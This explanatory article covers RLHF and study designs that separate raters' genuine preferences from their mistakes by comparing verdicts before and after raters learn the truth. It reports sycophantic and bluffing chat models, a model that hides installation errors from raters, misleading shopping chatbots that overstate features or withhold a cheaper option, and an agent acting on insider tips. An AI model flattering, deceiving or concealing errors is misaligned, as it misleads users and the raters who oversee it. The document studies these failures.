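# Comparing Uninformed and Informed Rater Judgments to Tell Preferences from Mistakes

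## What is RLHF, and what would it mean for a rater to be mistaken?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an output good but expect people to recognize a good one. Its best-known use is in chat systems such as ChatGPT, where people say which of several answers they prefer and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that people's behavior reveals their goals.

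But people also choose things by mistake. Someone who picks a flattering, confident or subtly wrong answer may want an answer like that, or may not have noticed what is wrong with it. The training data usually look the same either way. One way to find out is to give the person the information they were missing and ask them to choose again.

### How the training works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. For each of many prompts, the model writes two or more answers, and a rater marks the best one. A rater here is anyone who judges AI answers, whether a paid annotator, an expert, or an ordinary user. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the winning answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. On some interfaces, raters also mark how much better the winner is, on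 a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

Training needs verdicts on far more answers than people could ever read. So developers build a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability that a rater will choose one answer over the other:

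$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a rater picks A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88 percent if it is two points higher. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. This fitting doesn't take into account whether the answers are true, so if raters pick a false answer over a true one 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives the false answer a reward one point higher.

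In the last stage, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to where it started. Without it, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which this stage multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

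For example, suppose the starting model goes along with a user's error in 20 percent of its answers and corrects it in the other 80 percent. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answers 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward one point higher. The share of agreeing answers then rises to 65 percent at $\beta = 2$ and to 93 percent at $\beta = 4$. At the higher value, the model nearly always does what raters preferred only 73 percent of the time.

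RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text. In mathematics and programming, they can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, and AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert says that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. For advice and ordinary conversation, there is usually no automatic check.

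### Wanted, approved, rewarded

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names three quantities that are easy to confuse. The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Determining it typically requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is what individual raters approve, usually under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for those raters, typically the reward model.

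Raters overlook subtle errors, so their choices are an imperfect measure of which response is better. A reward model fitted to those choices also fails to penalize these errors, and the fitting can add other flaws.

"What is wanted" depends on who wants it. On a factual question, the developer presumably wants the correct answer, while a rater might prefer a reassuring one. Some requests have no correct answer, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where what people like is more or less all there is to go on. A rater is mistaken here when their verdict differs from what they themselves want, so a gap between correctness and approval does not by itself show a mistake.

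After RLHF, a chat model may be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them. It may also bluff, giving wrong answers in a confident tone. There are three broad explanations for these behaviors, and they differ in where the fault lies.

Raters may see that the praise in an answer is unearned or that a claim is false, and like the answer anyway. In that case their approval accurately reflects their taste, and the reward model may be a good copy of it.

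Raters may instead want correct answers but approve a wrong one because they believe it is correct. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from human approval and has no independent measure of what is desirable, so any answer that looks better than it is will receive a higher reward than it should.

The last possibility is that the raters judged correctly but the reward model copied their judgments badly. Suppose that in the starting model's answers, sounding confident and being right tend to go together. Raters reward the right answers, but the reward model learns to give high scores to confidence, and training then produces confident answers whether or not they are right. Lambert mentions a cruder version, in which a chat model learns to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score.

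A reward model that copies raters' judgments badly is the easiest of these problems to catch. Researchers can show raters the chat model's new answers, and if raters dislike the ones the reward model scores highly, the reward model is at fault. Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful because people who recognize a bad output can reject it. But the same check can't distinguish raters who like flattery from raters who don't recognize it, because both groups approve of the flattering answers.

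The explanations can also be true together, in any proportion. Lambert calls it an open research question which kinds of error in training produce sycophancy and similar failures. The question is hard to settle from approval alone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days, because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and whether users like an answer as separate considerations in setting rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the problem, though it suspects that several changes combined to cause it. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, but their approval, like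 a thumbs-up, doesn't show whether they knowingly enjoyed the flattery or took the praise at face value.

### One label, two raters

In an invented example, a user writes, "I've got a cold and some antibiotics left over from last year. They'll clear it up faster, right?" Answer A agrees warmly and suggests starting today. Answer B explains that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics act on bacteria, and that the pills would risk side effects without helping.

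Two raters see this pair, and both choose A. Marta knows that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, but B sounds to her like a scolding, and she thinks A is kinder to someone who feels ill. Joel doesn't care about the tone. He believes antibiotics cure colds, so he thinks B is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues describe these same two routes to a preference for agreement. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still favor the answer that is more supportive or saves the user's face. A rater may also favor the answer that matches their own misconception. Both choices enter the dataset as "A beats B".

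Repeating this comparison many times need not distinguish Marta from Joel. Suppose Marta values A's warmth at 3 points and B's accuracy at 2, so A leads by 1. Joel gives warmth no value, but he thinks A contains the better advice and values that at 1 point, so A leads by 1 for him too. By the formula above, each of them picks A 73 percent of the time, however often they are asked.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the person wants.

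The paper shows that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because absurd accounts are among the simplest. Any sensible account is also about as complex as one in which the person wants exactly the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply.

Standard practice does make such an assumption, though not a very good one. It treats people as choosing what they want, with some random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that human errors are more systematic, because they come from biases and lasting false beliefs. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about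 what the person values. Likewise, under the noise assumption, Joel's choices look like evidence that he wants bad medical advice.

### Telling them apart

The alternative is to change what the rater knows and see whether the choice changes. The naive verdict is the judgment a rater makes after seeing only the prompt and the answers, usually under time pressure. The informed verdict is a judgment on the same material after the rater has been told the truth or the outcome, or been given extra time, expert help or a written critique.

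Suppose Marta and Joel both read a short note from a pharmacist. Marta learns nothing new, so her scores don't change and she still picks A 73 percent of the time. Joel learns that B gave the better advice. If he values accurate advice at 2 points, as Marta does, he now scores B 2 points higher than A, and his rate of choosing A falls to 12 percent. This change in his choice is called a verdict reversal.

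The basic rule is that a choice looks like a preference if the rater keeps it once fully informed, and like a mistake if the rater withdraws it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, since the rule replaces the noise assumption with another assumption, that relevant information brings people's choices closer to what they want without changing what they want. For Joel and the pharmacist's note, this seems much more plausible than random noise, though an informed choice may not always reveal a preference.

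Different kinds of rater error need different remedies. If raters make random careless errors, collecting more ratings is enough because those errors tend to cancel out, but errors that raters share don't. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1, and evaluators always see that. Another is worth 10 when evaluators recognize its value, which happens 40 percent of the time, and they take it for worthless otherwise. The first kind wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although the second is worth more on average. Collecting a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of that 60 percent more precise.

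*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees a clean log may reasonably guess that nothing went wrong, and so prefer a run with a hidden error to one with a visible error. In the paper's model, raters choose according to how valuable they expect an action to be, given what they have seen. Standard RLHF then produces a system that does whatever looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. Showing the rater the full log would fix this example. Where that is impossible, developers can try to model what the rater saw and believed and correct for it. This recovers what the rater values in some cases but leaves it ambiguous in others.

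Better-informed feedback can correct mistakes if someone has the relevant information and the rater can use it. Those conditions can be hard to meet. Casper and colleagues class simple errors from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, meaning better practice within RLHF could address them. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks and the ease with which people can be misled as fundamental limits, which call for other methods alongside RLHF or in place of it.

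Where mistakes come from can matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone whose question contains a mistake is likely to believe it. If so, having someone else compare the answers would help with errors like Joel's. It would help much less with Marta, who never shared the belief.

If raters really do like flattery, neither more feedback nor better-informed feedback will fix the problem. A reward model trained on ratings from a thousand well-informed people like Marta will learn, correctly, that they like answer A. A developer who still doesn't want the chat model to talk that way has to act on something other than the ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common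 than they were in the starting model. This penalty works the same way whatever the raters' reasons were. It moves the model toward answers that raters like Joel would have chosen had they known more, but it overrules raters like Marta. The developer may have good grounds for overruling her that don't depend on her ratings, such as the fact that the user is the one who would be taking the pills.

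## How is a comparison of uninformed and informed judgments set up and scored?

Raters give their judgments, receive some information, and then judge again. The difficulty is in finding pairs on which taste and error lead to different choices, and in working out how many raters would have changed their verdicts without the information.

### Choosing the pairs

Marta and Joel judged a warm wrong answer against a plain correct one. That pair is a natural place to start because accuracy favors one answer and appeal favors the other. But judgments of that pair alone can't distinguish the two raters, so it helps to write four answers to each question: warm and right, warm and wrong, plain and right, and plain and wrong.

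A warm and correct answer to the question about the cold might say that colds are miserable, that it was sensible to ask first, and that the antibiotics won't help. This answer and the warm wrong one differ only in accuracy. With the values given earlier, Marta gets 3 points of warmth from either answer and 2 more from the accurate one, so she picks the wrong answer only 12 percent of the time. Joel, who still believes that antibiotics cure colds, picks it 73 percent of the time. The two raters' choices therefore differ in this comparison even before they are given any information. Between two correct answers, one warm and one plain, Marta picks the warm one about 95 percent of the time and Joel has no preference.

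Researchers can't vary accuracy and appeal independently for every kind of flattery. If a user states a false belief, no answer can both endorse it and be accurate. Researchers can instead vary the praise and tone while keeping the correction, or write another version of the prompt in which the belief is true, so that agreeing is correct.

Researchers also need a gold label, the answer counted as correct when they score the raters, and supplying one is a serious problem on many questions. The raters, in turn, need to see whatever the label depends on. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a pair of answers on which three raters working alone agreed with the original user's preference, while three raters with AI assistance all chose the other answer. The assistance included an objection that one answer's closing questions about a movie seemed out of place. But the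 raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, so, as the paper points out, their disagreement with the user doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

### Asking the same people twice, or asking different people

In *RLHS* (2025), the same people rate their satisfaction twice. They shop for an item with hidden features, question a chatbot about it, decide whether to buy, and give their first rating. Buyers then learn whether the item meets their requirements, and everyone rates again. The study also compares two chatbots trained in different ways, using separate people for each, with ten per chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios.

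Asking the same people both times lets researchers see who changed their answer and in which direction. With separate groups, they see only totals. If 45 percent of an uninformed group and 17.5 percent of an informed group choose the flattering answer, just over a quarter of raters may have switched away from it, or a larger number may have switched, some away from it and some toward it.

When raters judge the same pair twice, their first verdict can affect their second. By then they have spent longer on the pair, practiced the task, and have a first answer to defend. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, because people might judge it better the second time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their main comparison used ten separate groups of raters, one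 working unaided and nine with different kinds of AI help.

Practice mattered a good deal in that study. Unaided raters from the same pool got 75.1 percent of verdicts right in the first wave and 82.7 percent in a later one. If the researchers had compared unaided raters from the first wave with assisted raters from the later one, they could have credited the assistant with 7.6 points that the raters gained by themselves. When they compared different kinds of help, they avoided this by running an unaided group alongside the assisted ones. Another of their experiments had only assisted raters, and they compared these with the unaided raters from the first wave, so practice may explain part of the gain in that experiment.

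Political scientists face the same choice in survey experiments. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found that asking people the same question before and after a treatment makes the estimated effect much more precise and hardly biases it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this again on 13,163 US adults and found mostly the same, though effects were slightly weaker when people had already answered once. It is unclear how far this applies to rating AI answers, because a rater who has just learned that their chosen answer was false may be more reluctant to change their judgment than someone who has read a new argument about policy.

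A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone twice and randomly choose who gets information in between. Raters who get none form the re-asking group, and their changes show how much ratings change without new information. *RLHS* has a similar group that rated again without learning anything new, but its members selected themselves by not buying. They may have heard different things from the chatbot, or trusted it less, so researchers can't simply subtract their changes from the buyers'.

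In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own and then again after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, because the study had no control group that rescored the videos without seeing the AI's output, so the paper calls the improvement associational. The gold labels were also a problem, because the researcher who set them had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' unaided consensus instead, the improvement shrinks from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on how the consensus is computed.

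### Counting reversals

Suppose 200 raters each judge one pair of answers, and 90 of them choose the flattering wrong answer. All 200 then learn the truth and judge again. A matched group of 200, with the same starting split, also judges again but without learning anything.

| | Informed group | Re-asking group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the flattering wrong answer at first | 90 | 90 |
| Of these, switched away from it | 60 | 15 |
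| Chose the other answer at first | 110 | 110 |
| Of these, switched to the flattering one | 5 | 10 |
| Chose the flattering answer at the end | 35 (17.5%) | 85 (42.5%) |

The reversal rate should be given separately for each direction. In the informed group, 67 percent of raters who first chose the flattering answer switched away from it, and 4.5 percent of the others switched to it. In the re-asking group, the rates were 17 and 9 percent.

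A single overall rate would hide most of this. The informed group's rate is 65 out of 200, or 32.5 percent, and people can change their choices about that often for no apparent reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their first choices hidden, and favored the same answer 68 percent of the time. They were more consistent when they had called one answer much better (74 percent) than when they had called it slightly better (59 percent).

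Ten people is a small sample, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts about this much inconsistency. A rater who picks A 73 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will choose differently the second time on 39 percent of repeated pairs. The informed group in the example stands out because nearly all of its changes are in the same direction.

Some verdicts are so unstable that there may be no preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. If a rater like this changes a verdict after reading a note, it would be odd to say the note corrected a mistake.

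Re-asking can also reveal raters who favor one side of the screen or don't read. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses two simple checks of this kind in a study where people rate how similar two answers are. Raters see some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order, and some pairs consist of two identical answers.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, ignores everyone who stayed put. If the changes were only noise, about as many raters should switch one way as the other. With $b$ switches away from the flattering answer and $c$ switches toward it, the statistic is

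$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. For the informed group it is 55² / 65, or 46.5, far outside what chance would produce. For the re-asking group it is 5² / 25, or 1, which is unremarkable.

McNemar's test compares a group only with its own earlier verdicts, so researchers have to compare the two groups with each other to isolate the effect of the information. Support for the flattering answer fell 27.5 points in the informed group and 2.5 points in the re-asking group, a difference of 25 points. Of that difference, 22.5 points come from more raters switching away from the flattering answer (60 in the informed group, 15 in the re-asking group), and 2.5 points come from fewer raters switching to it (5 in the informed group, 10 in the re-asking group). With groups this small, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference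 is about 8.5 points.

Of the original 45 points, 2.5 disappear when raters are asked again, 25 disappear when they are given the information, and 17.5 remain. These figures are shares of a group and don't correspond neatly to individual raters. Of the 35 raters who make up the remaining 17.5 points, 30 chose the flattering answer both times and 5 chose it only after learning the truth.

Re-asking only the 90 raters who got it wrong would save money, but it would exaggerate how many errors re-asking alone corrects. Fifteen of them would switch without any information, which would look like a sixth of the errors corrected. In the whole group, other raters would switch to the flattering answer, so its support would fall only from 90 to 85.

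### False positives and repeated raters

Counting reversals doesn't require a gold label, since each rater is compared only with their earlier self. The false positive rate does require one. It is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted as correct}}{\text{all wrong answers shown}}$$

If raters see 100 wrong answers and accept 40, the false positive rate is 40 percent, regardless of how they judge the correct answers. A rater who becomes suspicious of everything will therefore score better, so it is worth checking that raters still accept correct answers. The rate also measures whether raters believe an answer is correct, not whether they like it. Marta picks the wrong answer about the antibiotics, but her choice would not count as a false positive because she doesn't think the answer is correct.

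Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that an answer was right, in steps of 25 percent, and counted confidence above 50 percent as accepting the answer. When they compared a model before and after RLHF, they used only questions that both versions had answered wrongly. Otherwise one version might have seemed more misleading because it failed on questions where errors are harder to spot.

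The arithmetic so far assumes 200 raters with one verdict each. Most studies have fewer raters, each judging many pairs, and one rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Someone who distrusts the information on one pair will probably distrust it on the next. Suppose that 20 raters had each judged ten pairs, and that a fifth of the variation in switching came from differences between raters. The standard correction for clustered data divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 200 verdicts would then be equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and treating them as 200 would overstate the certainty of the result.

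A mixed model deals with this by giving each rater, and usually each pair, its own starting point. In a simple version for the worked example,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{again} + \beta_2\,(\text{again} \times \text{informed}) + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{pair}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a rater picks the flattering answer, "again" is 1 for a repeat verdict and 0 for a first one, and "informed" is 1 for raters who got the information. The drift on re-asking is $\beta_1$, and the extra change due to information is $\beta_2$. The last two terms allow some raters to like flattery more than others and some pairs to be more tempting than others. Jain and colleagues used mixed logistic models to predict whether a verdict was correct, with a separate starting point for each conversation or example. Raters may also differ in how far information moves them, and a fuller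 model lets $\beta_2$ vary from person to person.

When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers can analyze each person's change in score. Brauer (2018) describes how to adjust for something else that changed between the two ratings, such as mood. The model predicts the change in score from the change in mood and the person's average mood, and its constant term estimates the effect of the treatment.

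### Why the 25 points are not all mistake

The re-asking group accounts for drift, practice and second thoughts. It can't account for influences that arrive with the information itself.

One of these is the wish to please the experimenter. A rater who reads a correction and then sees the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to see. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured this effect by deliberately changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds they estimated on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the worked example that would be about 5 or 6 points, perhaps a quarter of the 25. This conversion is rough, and telling raters which answer is true may be a stronger hint than most.

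Paying raters for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe instead of what the researcher seems to want, but the payments can also distort how confident they say they are. For judging programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, $4 and $2 at 75 percent confidence, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. A proper scoring rule would avoid this problem because people earn the most on average under it by reporting exactly what they believe.

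Paying raters for accuracy also suits only some questions. It makes sense for "Which answer is correct?", but it would turn "Which do you prefer?" into the same question. Once raters have read a note giving the right answer, they can earn more by copying it, whether or not they find it convincing.

Joel may switch because he now understands why antibiotics don't help with a cold, or because a pharmacist said so. Deferring to a pharmacist is sensible, and it still gets Joel closer to what he wants if he wants accurate advice. But if he would have followed any official-looking note, his switch is weak evidence that he had missed something in the answers.

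A changed verdict held with lower confidence is one possible sign of deference. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a trading agent that bought shares after insider tips and then reported its reasons to its manager. Three raters working alone correctly judged that the report was not deceptive, with 50 to 75 percent confidence. Three others, who had seen AI-written arguments for both verdicts, all judged it deceptive, with 25 to 50 percent confidence. The paper chose this case to illustrate a failure, so the case doesn't show how common the pattern is.

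Researchers can test deference more directly by giving raters deliberately wrong information. The crossed design includes pairs in which the warm answer is right, and for these some raters can be given an equally official note that calls it wrong. Suppose 90 of 200 raters choose the warm answer at first, and 30 of them abandon it after the false note, compared with 15 when they are simply asked again. Then the note's authority accounts for about 15 switches, or 7.5 percentage points. This probably underestimates deference to true notes, because raters who know the subject can reject a false one. Dong and colleagues used a version of this control, planting 26 wrong scores among those of their AI judge. Researchers should tell the raters the truth afterwards.

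Wording a note as a fact the rater can apply, such as "Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria," can reduce both deference and the wish to please. A note such as "Answer B is better" is mostly an instruction to choose B.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. It matters most when raters are told how things turned out. A rater who learns that an investment lost money may mark down the advice to buy it, and so seem to have found a flaw, even if the advice was a good bet at the time. To test for this, researchers can use false information, telling one group that the advice worked out well and another that it worked out badly, to see how much the invented outcome changes the ratings. They can also ask raters whether the advice was sound given what anyone could have known at the time.

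### Why the 17.5 points are not all preference

Some raters still choose the flattering answer because they don't believe the correction. Joel might remember taking antibiotics for a cold and feeling better two days later, and decide that the pharmacist is being overcautious. Since the information didn't change his belief, his second verdict is no better evidence of his preferences than his first.

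Others may keep their verdict to look consistent, which is easier if the screen reminds them what it was. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 annotators to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and the annotators missed the swap 91 percent of the time. After choosing an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one annotator praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. If people will defend a choice they didn't make, a reminder of their actual verdict could easily discourage them from changing it.

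Hiding the first verdict and leaving a few days between rounds should make raters less likely to stick to their earlier choice. A separate group can also get the information before giving any verdict, so that its members have no earlier choice to stick to. If only 14 percent of that group chose the flattering answer, then 3.5 of the 17.5 points would probably come from raters sticking to an earlier choice. Paying for accuracy can also help, because raters then lose money by defending an answer they no longer believe.

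It also matters whether raters have to judge again or may keep their first verdict. Dong and colleagues made revision optional, and the experts revised only 17 percent of their ratings even where the AI's score was right. Some presumably agreed with the AI already, and others may not have thought a small change worth the effort, so an unchanged score could mean either. Asking for a new verdict avoids this ambiguity.

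To separate disbelief from preference, researchers can ask raters both "Which answer is correct?" and "Which would you rather receive?" Suppose that, of the 35 raters who end with the flattering answer, 20 say that the plain answer is correct and 15 say that the flattering one is. Then 10 of the 17.5 points look like a preference for flattery among people who know it is wrong, and the other 7.5 look like disbelief. The same questions would help with the 60 raters who switched away. A rater who now says that the plain answer is correct, but would still rather receive the flattering one, has changed their belief but not their preference.

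A single question about which answer is more "helpful" would blur the difference between the answer raters prefer and the one they think is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking again can't reveal that they read it differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. Even with two questions, raters who have just said which answer is correct may feel that they ought to prefer it. Researchers can randomize the order of the questions or put them to different raters, but with different raters they can't see which people know the flattering answer is wrong and still prefer it.

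## What happens to ratings once raters learn the truth or see the outcome?

In the shopping experiment in *RLHS*, people were about as happy with a misleading chatbot as with a more truthful one, until they learned whether they had bought the right thing. Each of the 200 online participants shopped for one item, such as a television, with one requirement, such as 8K resolution. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item.

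Half of the shoppers used a chatbot trained with rewards for conversations that seemed satisfactory as soon as they ended. The other half used one rewarded for conversations that seemed satisfactory once the customer knew how the purchase had turned out. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
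| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility here is a score for the purchase itself. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest scores 1 and paying twice its price scores 0.5. The averages and spread of the scores imply that about half of the people using the immediate-feedback chatbot bought something that failed their requirement, compared with somewhere between 6 and 15 percent of those using the hindsight chatbot.

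A developer who compared the chatbots on first ratings alone would have found them almost equal, with the worse one slightly ahead. Among people using the hindsight chatbot, those who were more satisfied at first also tended to have made better purchases, but there was no significant relationship between initial satisfaction and purchase quality among people using the immediate-feedback chatbot.

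The second ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot also varied much more than the first, with a standard deviation of 1.55 instead of 0.94. This is consistent with some buyers finding that they had what they needed and others not. The average drop of 1.09 points probably combines a much larger drop for some people with little or no change for others.

### Why outcomes can remove the reward for misleading people

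*RLHS* explains the result by distinguishing two ways to value a conversation. The foresight value is how well the person expects things to go, given what they believe when the conversation ends:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and $b(z)$ is what they now believe about the world. $U(s, z)$ is how well things would go, on average, for someone who acts on that state of mind when the world is really in state $s$. The formula averages $U(s, z)$ over the possible states, weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is.

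The hindsight value takes its probabilities from somewhere else:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

The probabilities $p$ come from a world model, a separate model that predicts what the world is like and how things will turn out. The conversation still affects what the person does, but it no longer affects how good the consequences look to whoever is giving the feedback.

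Suppose a store's listing doesn't give a television's resolution, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is 8K. A customer who needs 8K gains 1 by buying the television if it is 8K and loses 1 if it isn't. If the chatbot admits that the resolution is unknown, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that the television is 8K, the customer becomes 95 percent sure of this and buys it. Claiming 8K has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, which is higher than the 0 from admitting the resolution is unknown, but its hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60, which is lower.

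This still works if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. If it estimated a 40 percent chance of 8K, the false claim would still score −0.20. At 70 percent the claim would score 0.40, and training would reward the chatbot for talking the customer into a bad purchase. But the chatbot couldn't raise that estimate by being more persuasive, as long as the conversation isn't an input to the world model. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for inflating people's expectations, though a sufficiently wrong world model can still reward bad advice.

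Waiting for real customers to buy things and regret them would be slow, and for medical or financial advice it could be harmful, so the researchers simulated the process. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, supplied the outcome and judged which of two stores had given better service, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. In one set of simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average utility of its customers' purchases was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. When the researchers ran the simulation with the small model they were training instead of the 70B model, utility was still 0.12.

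The evaluator also has to see enough of the later consequences. The paper's mathematical analysis gives later consequences less weight than earlier ones. If each step counts 10 percent less than the one before, then without hindsight, leaving out the unseen steps can distort a comparison by up to nine times the range of a single step's reward. With 20 steps of hindsight, the limit falls to about 1.1 times that range. The analysis assumes that people who have seen the outcome judge it correctly apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover people who misread what happened to them.

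Raters might well misread the outcome. If Joel takes leftover antibiotics for his cold, he will get better in a few days, as he would have without them, and he would probably rate the bad advice even higher afterwards. Hindsight is unusually reliable in the shopping task because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't.

Even in the shopping task, the outcome can leave out important information. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight chatbot presented the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. In this version of the training, feedback covered only the item the customer chose, so the customer would have learned that the racks were adjustable but not that another suitable dishwasher cost $180 less. The researchers present this as a failure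 of their method, which can still encourage a chatbot to withhold information that the customer will never get.

### What the second ratings leave uncertain

The researchers assigned the requirements, so buying a television without 8K resolution was a mistake by definition. A real customer might have taken the television home and decided the picture looked fine. The experiment shows that people become less satisfied when they learn they have failed at an assigned task. It couldn't have detected someone like Marta, who knows what is wrong with an answer and likes it anyway.

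The study also had no group that simply rated the same conversation again, so some of the drop could come from second thoughts. The hindsight chatbot's steady ratings make this less likely to be the main cause. If asking again were enough to lower ratings by a whole point, its ratings should have fallen too, unless good news offset the drop. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new, and the utility scores suggest they could be as many as 45 percent of the hindsight chatbot's users.

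At most about 22 percent of the people who used the immediate-feedback chatbot bought nothing. If their ratings stayed the same, buyers' ratings fell by an average of between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Some of this drop may reflect disappointment with the product rather than a new judgment of the advice. The second rating also asked people to consider their long-term satisfaction, which is somewhat different from how the conversation went.

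A more basic limitation is that both chatbots learned from a language model's judgments. To check whether this simulated customer behaved like real ones, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with people in only 80 percent of scenarios would still match all ten about one time in nine. The human experiment is good evidence that people react to outcomes, but weaker evidence that feedback from real people would have produced an equally misleading chatbot.

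### Approval and regret in real conversations

Users of real chatbots bring their own problems, and some later find out how the advice worked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's consumer chat service. They focused on conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that their partner is manipulative, call the partner toxic, and write a breakup message for the user to send.

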